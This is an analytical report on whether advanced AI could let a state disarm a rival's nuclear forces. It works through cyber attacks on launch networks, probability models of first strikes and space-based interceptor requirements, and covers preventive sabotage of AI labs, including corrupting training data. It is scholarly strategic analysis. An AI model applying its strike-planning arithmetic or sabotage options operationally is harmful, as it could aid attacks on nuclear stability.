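Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more. The defender of a closed network has all the code, so it can run the same AI tools as an attacker on the whole system. It can also test repairs on the real equipment. But it must check every repair carefully, because a bad update could itself stop a missile from launching. A flaw that a company can fix in days might therefore stay open on a nuclear network for much longer.

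How quickly and completely the defender fixes flaws matters a great deal. Suppose each of the five routes for launch orders has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker with access block that route. The defender fixes 90 on each route, and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding each of the remaining ten. The attacker is then more than 99 per cent likely to be able to block all five routes. If the defender fixes 99 flaws on each route, the attacker's chance falls to about 3 per cent.

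A country with advanced AI and the money to replace faulty equipment can probably get close to the second case, and it can keep a few simple backups that contain no software. A poorer country that buys foreign components and lacks good AI tools may remain in the first case. AI probably helps defenders more than attackers in the United States, China and Russia, but helps attackers more in North Korea or Pakistan. A major power could still be at a disadvantage for a while if an opponent got a much better model first, and some writers expect superhuman AI to overcome even well-defended networks.

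### The problem of a secret advantage

A government can display its nuclear missiles without making them much less dangerous, but if it revealed how it would disable an opponent's missiles with a cyber attack, the opponent would repair the flaw that the attack exploits. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem and argue that it makes cyber attacks better for winning a war than for preventing one.

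In a crisis, the attacker knows it has an advantage and sees little reason to back down. The victim does not know its deterrent has failed, so it stands firm too. If both sides knew, the victim would probably compromise. The table gives Gartzke and Lindsay's predictions for a crisis in which each side waits for the other to yield.

| What the victim detects | Its forces are sound | An attacker has compromised its forces |
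|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence works | High risk of war |
| An intrusion it cannot remove | A bluff may succeed, or the victim may fire early | Coercion may succeed, or the victim may fire early |
| An intrusion it removes | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

They expect the danger to be greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is more likely to break into its opponent's systems and the weak state is less likely to notice.

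Green and Long (2017) point out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a state with a secret capability can announce it instead of staying silent, but its opponent may not believe the claim. The state can also reveal what a weapon does while lying about how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union know that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding Soviet spies false technical information. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure.

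The encouraging example of stealth may not carry over to cyberattack, because an aircraft that is hard to see on radar remains so after the opponent learns of it, while a software flaw may disappear with one update. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that a reputation for skilled hacking might still make opponents more cautious in general. However, opponents cannot learn from that reputation how badly they would fare in a particular crisis.

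Some experimental evidence suggests that secret access to an opponent's nuclear command network emboldens the state that has it. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a crisis with an equally strong opponent. Some teams had such access, some had a weakness in their own network, some had both and some had neither.

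In the game, teams with a way into the opponent's network became overconfident and were more willing to attack the opponent's nuclear forces. Teams with a weakness of their own tended to delegate launch authority or rely on automation, but did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The players were not national leaders and no lives were at stake, so the game is better evidence that these choices are tempting than of how often a real government would make them.

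Secrecy may also make overconfidence harder to correct. Lindsay argues in *Digital Strangelove* that classifying cyber options protects them but also makes it harder for officials to coordinate their use. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many participants have to take secret capabilities on trust. One American wargamer called these capabilities "magic pixie dust". If a president were told in a crisis that the enemy's missiles would not fire, perhaps few advisers would know enough to object.

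## How likely is a disarming strike to succeed?

A disarming strike's chance of success depends on how likely the attacker is to destroy each weapon and how many weapons it has to destroy. Combining the two in a simple probability model shows why an attack that destroys almost all the weapons on average can still leave the attacker facing retaliation.

### The basic model

An attacker's chance of destroying a hidden launcher is the chance of finding it times the chance of destroying it once found. If one warhead destroys a located launcher with probability *k*, two independent warheads both fail with probability (1 − *k*)². With *k* at 80 per cent, both fail 4 per cent of the time, so the pair destroys the launcher 96 per cent of the time. An attacker that finds 99 per cent of launchers and fires two such warheads at each one it finds therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of destroying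 any given launcher.

If an attacker has a probability *p* of destroying each launcher, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all *N* launchers is *p* raised to the power *N*. An attacker has a 36 per cent chance of destroying all of 20 launchers if *p* is 95 per cent, and a 37 per cent chance of destroying all of 100 if *p* is 99 per cent.

The two results are close because one launcher survives on average in both cases. When the average number of survivors, *m*, is small compared with the whole force, the chance that none survives is roughly e^(−*m*), which is 37 per cent if *m* is one. In that case, the chance that exactly one survives is also about 37 per cent, and the chance that two or more survive is 26 per cent.

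A disarming strike against a large nuclear force must be extremely reliable. *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis, 2025) reports a Pentagon estimate that China has about 400 intercontinental missiles. The table gives the success rate an attacker needs against each target.

| Number of targets | For an even chance of destroying all | For a 90% chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|
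| 20 | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 400 | 99.83% | 99.97% |

No military could confirm the success rate in the bottom right corner through realistic trials, because an attacker with that rate would fail only about once in 3,800 attempts.

AI would mainly raise the chance of finding each launcher. The next table shows the chance of destroying every one of 20 launchers if each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a launcher the attacker has found.

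| Warheads per launcher | Attacker finds 90% of launchers | Attacker finds 99% of launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 5% | 36% |
| Three | 10% | 70% |

Extra warheads help much more once the attacker can find nearly every launcher. If it has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each of 20 launchers, even unlimited warheads that never fail give it only a 12 per cent chance of destroying them all, because it cannot aim at launchers it has not found.

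### When launchers survive or die together

In practice, the outcomes for different launchers are rarely independent. Suppose again that 20 launchers each have a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, but that a single cause determines whether they all survive or are all destroyed. The attacker then has a 95 per cent chance of destroying the whole force and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none of it. One launcher still survives on average, but total success and total failure are both much more likely than if the outcomes were independent.

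Suppose an attacker has broken the code used to tell launcher crews where to go. It can destroy each launcher 99.9 per cent of the time if the code is unchanged, but only 70 per cent of the time if the defender has secretly changed it. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the code is unchanged, the attacker has an 88 per cent chance of destroying all 20 launchers. Averaging the two rates and treating each launcher's survival as independent would give only 53 per cent, even though every attack depends on the same code. If the defender has changed the code, however, about six launchers will survive, and the attacker may not find out until they fire.

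A defender can overlook a weakness that many of its launchers share. According to Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), Chinese crews could launch their mobile missiles only from sites they had surveyed in advance. An attacker that found and destroyed every such site would have stopped the missiles without hitting any launchers. Newer missiles may be less restricted, but an attacker would look for similar dependencies, such as a fuel depot or radio relay that many crews share.

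An error that affects the whole strike limits its chance of success, however many weapons the attacker uses. If the plan depends on an assumption about how many launchers the opponent owns, and that assumption has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 90 per cent.

Outside analysts also have to guess at the inputs. *The Case For Campaign Analysis* (2021) recommends giving a model a range of plausible values for each input and reporting the range of results. This is important for disarming strikes because small changes in the inputs can greatly change the result. Against 100 launchers, a success rate of 98 per cent per launcher gives a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all, while 99.9 per cent gives a 90 per cent chance. Nobody outside government, and perhaps nobody inside it, can tell which rate is closer to the truth.

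The inputs also change as each side responds to the other. Glaser and Fetter (2016) argued that China could protect its mobile missiles with measures such as decoys. In a published exchange (Green, Long and Kroenig 2017), Green and Long accused Glaser and Fetter of the "fallacy of the last move" for ending their analysis with China's countermeasure and leaving out the American reply. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to any analysis that ends with the attacker's latest sensor and leaves out the defender's response.

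### Wu's model of China's forces

China is the best test case for such models, because for decades it faced a much stronger opponent and had few missiles that could reach the United States. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and applied it to three hypothetical cases: a Soviet attack on China in 1984, and American attacks on China in 2000 and 2010.

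In the model, an attacker can destroy missiles in garrisons and silos if its weapons are accurate enough. In a crisis, China's mobile launchers move from their garrisons to underground sites, and the attacker has several chances to detect them. The model then estimates whether China could still retaliate.

China's ability to retaliate was weakest in 2000, before it introduced the road-mobile DF-31 missile. The DF-31 had improved China's position by 2010, but China still could not be confident of landing a single warhead on the United States. Wu concluded that China's ability to retaliate had been "far from assured" throughout, and that its standard for effective deterrence must therefore be very low.

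### China in 2025 and 2035

The CSIS article that compared Israel's hunt for Iranian launchers with earlier campaigns also applies Wu's model to an American first strike on China in 2025 and 2035. It projects that none of China's silo missiles would survive in 2025 and at most two or three would in 2035. Mobile missiles would also fare very badly in a peacetime attack. If the force were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 mobile launchers would survive, carrying fewer than 30 working warheads of 425 kilotons each.

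The silo result agrees with the published accuracy figures. If the United States fired two warheads at each of 350 silos, and each warhead had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, three or four silos would survive on average. At 80 per cent, 14 would survive. The assumptions are inconsistent, though. In the text, the silo fields are full of armed missiles, but in the note to the chart, only half the missiles carry warheads in peacetime. If the calculation used the half-armed force, arming all the missiles would roughly double the number of armed missiles that survived.

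An attack on China's silos would take 700 warheads, about 40 per cent of those the United States has deployed. CSIS assumes Washington would hold half its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia, which would leave fewer than 200 warheads for all the mobile launchers, airfields and submarine bases. Conventional cruise missiles could hit some of these targets, but they cannot reach the silo fields deep inside China, and a war over Taiwan might already have used up most of the missiles.

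The estimate for mobile launchers is less certain because it depends on American surveillance continuing to improve while Chinese crews disperse in much the same way as in Wu's 2020 model. More launchers would survive if crews used more sites or kept more launchers away from garrison in peacetime. The count of fewer than 30 working warheads is also based on a cautious Chinese planner's view of reliability. An American president deciding whether to attack would, out of caution, have to assume that nearly all the surviving warheads worked.

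The calculation also leaves out submarines. CSIS considers China's submarines probably not survivable, and notes that their missiles could not reach most of the United States from protected waters. But China always keeps one at sea, and if that submarine escaped and could hit the west coast, even the most successful strike on land-based missiles would not disarm China.

The model's most important omission is launch on warning. It assumes that China's silo missiles would still be in the ground when the American warheads arrived. CSIS acknowledges that the silos would do much more for China if it could launch the missiles under attack, but notes that China had only three early-warning satellites. But even an unreliable warning system would change the result. If all 350 silos held armed missiles and China had a one in ten chance of firing them in time, an average of 35 would escape, more than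 ten times the average number that survive in the model. The attacker would have a nine in ten chance of facing two or three silo missiles and a one in ten chance of facing all 350.

CSIS estimates that few Chinese nuclear weapons would survive a disarming strike, but it concludes that trying to exploit the American advantage would be dangerous and that damage limitation remains very difficult.

### What missile defence adds

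An attack that leaves China with 30 warheads has failed as a disarming strike, but missile defence might stop some of those 30. Chinese analysts have long worried about this combination of a first strike and missile defence. Li and Nie (2009) examined it in *An Investigation of China–U.S. Strategic Stability*, when China had about 20 truck-mounted long-range missiles with one warhead each and the United States had moved about 1,000 submarine warheads to bases in the Pacific. They thought China could still protect its ability to retaliate with fairly cheap countermeasures.

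A first strike makes missile defence far more effective because it leaves fewer warheads to intercept. The table assumes that the United States fires its 44 existing interceptors, spread as evenly as possible across the incoming warheads, and that each has an independent 55 per cent chance of hitting its target (Pimpale's estimate).

| Warheads fired in retaliation | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
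|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 72% |
| 30 | 10 | Almost zero |
| 100 | 76 | Almost zero |

The 44 interceptors could probably stop an attack by five warheads, though they would do little against 100. But they all use similar sensors, so a decoy that fools one may fool the rest. If that happened, the 99.5 per cent figure would be far too high.

President Trump's Golden Dome programme, announced in January 2025, would add interceptors in orbit to ram missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release their warheads and decoys. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) calculates how many interceptors this would take.

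Space-based missile defence needs many interceptors because a satellite in low orbit cannot stay above a missile field. In one modelled case, a Chinese missile burns for 190 seconds and the defence needs 30 seconds to detect it and release an interceptor. That leaves 160 seconds, in which the interceptor can fly 640 kilometres at 4 kilometres per second. Allowing another 25 kilometres for the radius of the silo field, it can defend a circle of about 1.4 million square kilometres. But its orbit carries it over a band around the Earth of about 345 million square kilometres, so only about one interceptor in 248 is within reach at any moment. Stopping 110 missiles fired together therefore takes about 27,000 interceptors in orbit.

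The table gives three of their results for this type of interceptor and a 30-second delay.

| Missiles to stop | Time available after launch | Interceptors needed | Initial cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean mobile missiles (hypothetical fast-burning type) | 100 s | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 110 Chinese missiles from one silo field | 190 s | 27,319 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
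| 34 Russian Sarmat missiles from one silo field | 345 s | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

For comparison, SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite network today, has about 10,500 satellites. The Russian case looks cheap because it allows the interceptors another 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time most warheads may already have separated. All three estimates favour the defence because they provide only one interceptor for each missile, with no spares for misses, and price each interceptor at $1.3 million before launch, which Lair and colleagues call the extreme low end.

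The number of interceptors the United States needs is proportional to the number of missiles it must stop, so a first strike would greatly reduce it. If only three Chinese silo missiles survived, about 750 interceptors would be enough, at an initial cost of roughly $3 billion. If 22 mobile missiles survived and fired together from an area as small as the silo field, the United States would need about 5,500 interceptors, at $24 billion. A constellation much too small to stop a full Chinese attack might stop the missiles that survived an American first strike, so China has reason to see even a modest system as support for such a strike.

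Faster software would help the defence a little. Cutting the delay from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of interceptors needed for the Chinese silo field from about 33,000 to 23,000. But Lair and colleagues point out that 15 seconds would leave people practically no time to decide, and that such a system might attack a peaceful space launch.

China could cancel this gain many times over by building missiles that burn faster. In the same model, cutting the burn time from 190 seconds to 100 raises the requirement from 248 interceptors per missile to about 1,200. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated that a missile with a 100-second burn would be only about 5 per cent heavier. According to a report to an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, designers could cut the burn to 60 seconds and lose less than 20 per cent of the payload. Stopping each missile would then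 take about 5,200 interceptors, so stopping even three surviving missiles would require a constellation larger than Starlink.

A defender could also shoot at the satellites, blind their sensors with lasers, or launch cheap unarmed rockets to use up the interceptors, but some of the equipment for this might not survive a first strike. A short burn time is more dependable because it is built into every surviving missile. Geography also protects some forces, since a constellation designed to cover China would not pass over Russian submarines in the Barents Sea.

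### How many surviving warheads are enough?

The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959 that a small country would deter the Soviet Union if it could deliver a single thermonuclear bomb on Moscow with certainty. It is harder to say how much certainty deterrence needs. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent.

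Healey was discussing whether the United States would be willing to retaliate on its allies' behalf, but Wu applies the idea to whether weapons would survive. Meeting the two standards requires very different arsenals. If each launcher independently has a 3 per cent chance of surviving an attack, a country with two launchers has about a 6 per cent chance of keeping at least one. It would need about 100 launchers to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

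According to Wu, a country that wants to be sure of retaliating after a complete surprise attack has four options. It can build a very large arsenal, keep at least one very quiet submarine at sea, hold silo missiles ready to launch on warning, or keep mobile missiles moving at random. China had none of these in 2013. It relied on an attacker's doubt that a first strike would destroy every Chinese weapon, which scholars call first-strike uncertainty. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the Chinese nuclear programme, had asked only for a "rudimentary" means of striking back.

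History suggests that some doubt about whether a disarming strike would succeed is not always enough to deter nuclear threats. The Soviet Union made such threats against China in 1969, five years after the first Chinese nuclear test. Wu finds that Moscow and Washington began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only after it had deployed the DF-3, an intermediate-range missile, in the mid-1970s. China's leaders were not confident in that ability until the mid-1980s, when their missile forces could carry out a launch independently.

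By that standard, the 30 or so warheads that CSIS expects to survive in the 2030s would be plenty. In Wu's model, far fewer would have survived in 2010, and the United States did not attack. That is weak evidence about the threshold, because Washington had many other reasons not to start a nuclear war. Thirty warheads might also reassure Chinese leaders less if the United States were building a defence meant to stop an attack of about that size.

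Wu argues that uncertainty can be stabilising. Each government knows the faults of its own forces but tends to overestimate its opponent's forces, so both are cautious. This caution may protect a weak nuclear power more than a few extra warheads would. Better surveillance could take it away, since an attacker that could count the launchers and watch how the crews operate would have less reason to assume the worst.

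## Could superhuman AI nullify nuclear retaliation?

A country far ahead in AI might improve its sensors, weapons and missile defences at the same time. If it moved quickly enough, it could find, destroy or intercept nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival adapted. Writers on AI call such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant an advantage large enough for complete world domination. Pimpale uses it more narrowly, for the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

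Even the narrower version is demanding, because the United States, for example, would have to disarm both Russia and China. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of disarming each, it would have an 81 per cent chance of disarming both.

Most of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be at least as good as people at nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would be far better. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is whether progress in AI turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. If they adapt too slowly, their forces will be vulnerable for a time.

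### Pimpale's route to a disarming force

Pimpale's argument does not require superintelligence. It assumes that AI can do most programming and almost all routine office work, and that either the United States or China is well ahead. The leading country then takes five steps:

1. *Cheaper engineering.* AI does most of the design and project management for military hardware and cuts its cost about tenfold.
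2. *Mass surveillance.* Large constellations of radar and laser satellites search for mobile launchers and submarines, and underwater drones follow the submarines.
3. *Faster-arriving weapons.* Submarines fire missiles on low trajectories that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Cyber attacks and strikes on leaders delay the response further.
4. *Mass interceptors.* Thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit stop the missiles that survive.
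5. *Smaller warheads.* Greater accuracy cuts civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which makes the attack easier for a government to contemplate.

This is the programme that Pimpale expects to take two to five years.

The other steps depend on the cost savings in the first. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country building interceptors will run out of money first. In Pimpale's example for AI Frontiers, AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. As evidence that such savings are possible, Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on making and operating the rockets.

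These figures alone do not support a tenfold saving. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the $10 million interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million, several times as much as the missile. Pimpale replies that the price of components also includes a lot of office work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand. This argument is plausible for specialised electronics made in small numbers, but less so for fuel or rocket bodies.

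The argument depends most on missile defence. Pimpale says it makes the whole scheme viable, because even a well-executed strike would probably miss some weapons. Missile defence may have to stop more missiles than Pimpale expects, since radar and laser satellites can detect almost no trace of a slow, deep submarine. A rival can also weaken missile defence by building missiles with shorter burn times. By Lair and colleagues' figures, 100,000 interceptors in orbit could stop about 400 missiles fired together from one silo field if each missile burned for 190 seconds, but only about 19 if each burned for 60 seconds.

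### What can AI speed up?

Pimpale uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to explain why experiments would still hold back a weapons programme. Under this law, speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part takes. Suppose a ten-year programme consists of six years of design and analysis and four years of building and testing. If AI did the design and analysis instantly, the programme would still take four years.

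The table applies this distinction to the main parts of a disarming strike.

| Task | What AI could do quickly | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Reanalyse old recordings; write software to steer drones | Record the rival's newest submarines; build drones; test them at sea |
| Finding mobile launchers | Search satellite images; look for patterns in how crews move | Build and launch more satellites |
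| Intercepting missiles | Design interceptors; write guidance software | Build factories; launch interceptors into orbit; test them against realistic decoys |
| Blocking launch orders | Find flaws in software | Gain access to closed networks |

Superhuman AI might also shorten the work in the last column by designing better factories and robots to run them, but people and institutions could cause delays. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of an AI that works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. Somebody would still have to set up production, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about using the drones, often while their members disagreed.

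*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), presents a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. The paper notes that researchers have made very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. A century of progress might also extend detection range less than one would expect, because a magnetic sensor's range grows so slowly with its sensitivity.

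Winter-Levy worries that a country could get better at analysing data it already collects without a rival noticing. The rival would notice an ocean filled with sensors or a huge missile defence system, and would have time to respond. Better analysis would probably help most against mobile launchers, since satellites already photograph the roads they use. It would help less against submarines in the open ocean, where there may be no sensor close enough to record them.

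Pimpale suggests that a country could also hide some of its new hardware, for example by disguising nuclear weapons in orbit as a space data centre. This would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and a single spy could expose it. A secret force would also be useful only if the country attacked, whereas a force built openly might make the rival give in without war. But an open build-up would give the rival time to develop countermeasures. Pimpale expects the leading country's better AI to overcome them faster than the rival could invent new ones.

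### Would a superhuman attacker face the same obstacles?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani raise four main objections to a disarming strike: sensors have physical limits, the attacker can't test the strike realistically, the attacker would need to be nearly certain of success, and the defender has cheap countermeasures. Superhuman AI would weaken some of these objections more than others.

The physical limits would remain, although a superhuman AI might find a detection method that nobody has thought of. Better simulations could partly make up for the lack of tests, but only to the extent that the attacker knew the rival's secrets.

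Lalwani illustrates the need for certainty with a scenario in which an adviser tells the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons, and the president must decide whether to believe it. A president who had relied on the system for years might trust it more than Lalwani expects, but its good record would come mostly from questions whose answers people could check.

Many countermeasures, such as decoys, nets over roads and faster driving, do not require advanced AI. An attacker with superhuman AI might see through a particular decoy, but it would have to be sure it had seen through all of them.

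Fearon points out that if we are free to imagine AI with any power we like, no policy could protect against it. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do. If a general chooses between several plans of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice before the general gives the order. A launcher crew could choose its next hiding place in the same way, so an attacker could not predict it from the crew's past habits and would have to see the launcher move.

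States could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon suggests that a state facing near-perfect missile defences could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country or hide weapons on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, a state might put its missile submarines in a large lake, an idea Fearon attributes to Andrew Lim, who suggested lakes such as Superior and Baikal.

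Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that AI could easily disable nuclear weapons, because the technology is old and fairly simple, but they concede that hackers might attack the systems that carry launch orders. A state that feared this could let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly cancels it. It could also threaten to cause a nuclear winter by exploding a large stockpile on its own territory, where no interceptor could stop it. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous.

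They conclude that winning the race to AGI would not let a country rule the world if nuclear deterrence survived. The winner might win wars in third countries more easily, because its rivals would not risk nuclear war over those countries. If deterrence failed, the world would become much more dangerous no matter who had won the race.

The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that even a large lead in AI would not give an attacker enough confidence in a first strike alone, but that a first strike combined with missile defence might work. It argues that a nuclear deterrent mainly gives a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to develop its own AI. The essay predicts that China will keep up well enough to protect its deterrent, but that Russia will fall further behind because it has almost no AI industry, until it is vulnerable to political collapse, as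 the Soviet Union was.

Such a decline would reduce Russia's influence but not necessarily its ability to retaliate. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet have had little success coercing it. However, North Korea has never faced an opponent whose technology advanced by decades in a year or two.

The essay's author adds in a comment that automation could make an attacker willing to accept more damage. A government that no longer needed its population to run the economy might care less about losing cities, especially if its leaders were safe, so it could be willing to attack with a smaller technological lead.

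### What if powerful AI arrives sooner?

Pimpale's scenario is set between 2032 and 2038, but some forecasters now expect much more capable AI well before then. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate by the research organisation METR that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI.

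In 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* presented differing forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Karl Mueller of RAND did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt it widely.

If the necessary AI arrived at the end of 2027 and a disarming force then took two to five years to build, as Pimpale estimates, the force would be ready between late 2029 and late 2032. Pimpale's own dates would put it between 2034 and 2043. Starting earlier might slow the work, because the attacker would begin with fewer satellites, factories and rockets.

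The defender would also be less prepared. It probably could not design and build a new class of submarine in that time, so it would have to rely on quicker measures such as decoys, more frequent patrols and launch on warning. China's new submarines and larger set of early-warning satellites might not be ready by an early date.

The size of the lead matters as much as the date. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed at seven months, China would have equally good AI at least 17 months before the United States finished its disarming force. However, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow rapidly once AI did AI research. Even an unchanged lead would matter more if progress sped up. At ten times the normal speed, seven months would bring almost six years of ordinary progress.

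Theft could shorten the lead over China. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. China would still need enough computers to run the model and factories to build what it designed.

### Why might a rival act before the lead matures?

A country that is falling behind in AI has an incentive to act early. Pimpale argues that attempts to close the gap work only before the leader has trained sufficiently capable systems. The country could disrupt the leader's supply of chips, corrupt its training data or sabotage its training runs. It could also attack the leader's data centres, but this would probably start a war.

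*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals will sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI, and proposes using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar prediction with game theory. In its simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each sabotages the other because the race is treated as a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which sabotage is the better choice whatever the other side does.

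A rival's incentive to act early depends on how suddenly it expects AI to produce a military advantage. Pruet and colleagues argue that the weaker country would lose more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits arrive gradually, but that waiting could be worse if they arrive abruptly and are decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that preventive war is especially plausible if the leading country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

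The rival may also misjudge how close the leader is. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute contrasts this with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. A new AI system would leave no such physical trace. A government might therefore overlook a real breakthrough or act on a false report of one.

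Belief in a first-mover advantage could be enough to change policy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

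A lagging country could also wait. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies lead and then copy their advances, which would be much safer than attacking them. Waiting makes sense only if China expects to catch up before the United States can use its lead.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare for advanced AI without depending on winning the race. They argue that the expectation of an overwhelming, lasting first-mover advantage is driving a dangerous competition. They propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Fearon similarly advises states to make their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons more robust. States that did so before a rival gained a large lead in AI would have less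 reason to attack that rival's laboratories.

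## Do vulnerable deterrents make war more likely?

A country that expects to lose its nuclear weapons in an attack has a reason to use them early. An opponent that recognizes this may strike first. Scholars disagree about how far real governments would follow this logic.

### First-strike stability

Glenn Kent and David Thaler of RAND call a nuclear balance stable if neither side thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. To assess this *first-strike stability*, they compare how badly each side would fare if it struck first and if it struck second. Their method, described in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), considers only each side's weapons and how it deploys them. *Crisis stability*, as Loss explains, also covers psychology and perception. Kent, DeValk and Thaler had concluded in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988) that the type and basing of weapons affect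 stability more than their number.

*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) gives a simple model of the choice between striking first and waiting. It defines a government's "critical risk" as the chance of an enemy attack above which striking first looks better.

Suppose a country would lose 50 cities if its opponent struck first, but only 25 if it struck first, because its attack would destroy half of the opponent's weapons. If the country puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p*, it would lose an average of 50*p* cities by waiting and 25 by striking. Striking therefore looks better once *p* is above 50 per cent. The table shows how this threshold falls as the opponent's weapons become more vulnerable.

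| Share of the opponent's weapons that would survive | Cities lost by striking first | Cities lost if the opponent strikes first | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 50 | 90% |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 10% | 5 | 50 | 10% |

The country loses nothing if there is peace, so it prefers peace in every row. But if two such countries both had the forces in the last row, and each thought there was a 15 per cent chance that the other would attack, both would strike.

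Ellsberg concluded that a country can make its opponent less nervous by protecting its own weapons, as long as the protection does not also improve its first strike. He therefore criticised a proposal to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would have made an American first strike more effective but added little to American retaliation, because the Soviet Union could easily have destroyed them. A satellite network for tracking launchers also makes a first strike more effective. Missile defence can reduce the damage a country would suffer from retaliation after striking first, and Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that nationwide defences generally eroded stability.

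If only one country's weapons are vulnerable, its stronger opponent is the one that could save cities by striking first. The vulnerable country would save few of its own cities by firing early, because the opponent's submarines are secure. It might still fire a few weapons to frighten the opponent into stopping, or because it could not bear to lose its deterrent without using it.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

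The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether each side's fear of a surprise attack could increase the other's. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling 1958) and later in *The Strategy of Conflict*, he compared the two sides to an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, perhaps out of the same fear.

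Schelling gave each side a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for attacking alone, −0.5 for suffering an attack without attacking, and 0 if both attack. He also assumed that each side might attack irrationally or by mistake even when it had decided to wait. If the chance of such an attack is 20 per cent on each side, waiting has an expected payoff of 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80 per cent, waiting has an expected payoff of 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

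To his surprise, the fears did not build on each other. If both sides calculate correctly and know the odds, worrying about the other side's worries adds nothing to the original danger, which either is large enough to justify an attack or isn't.

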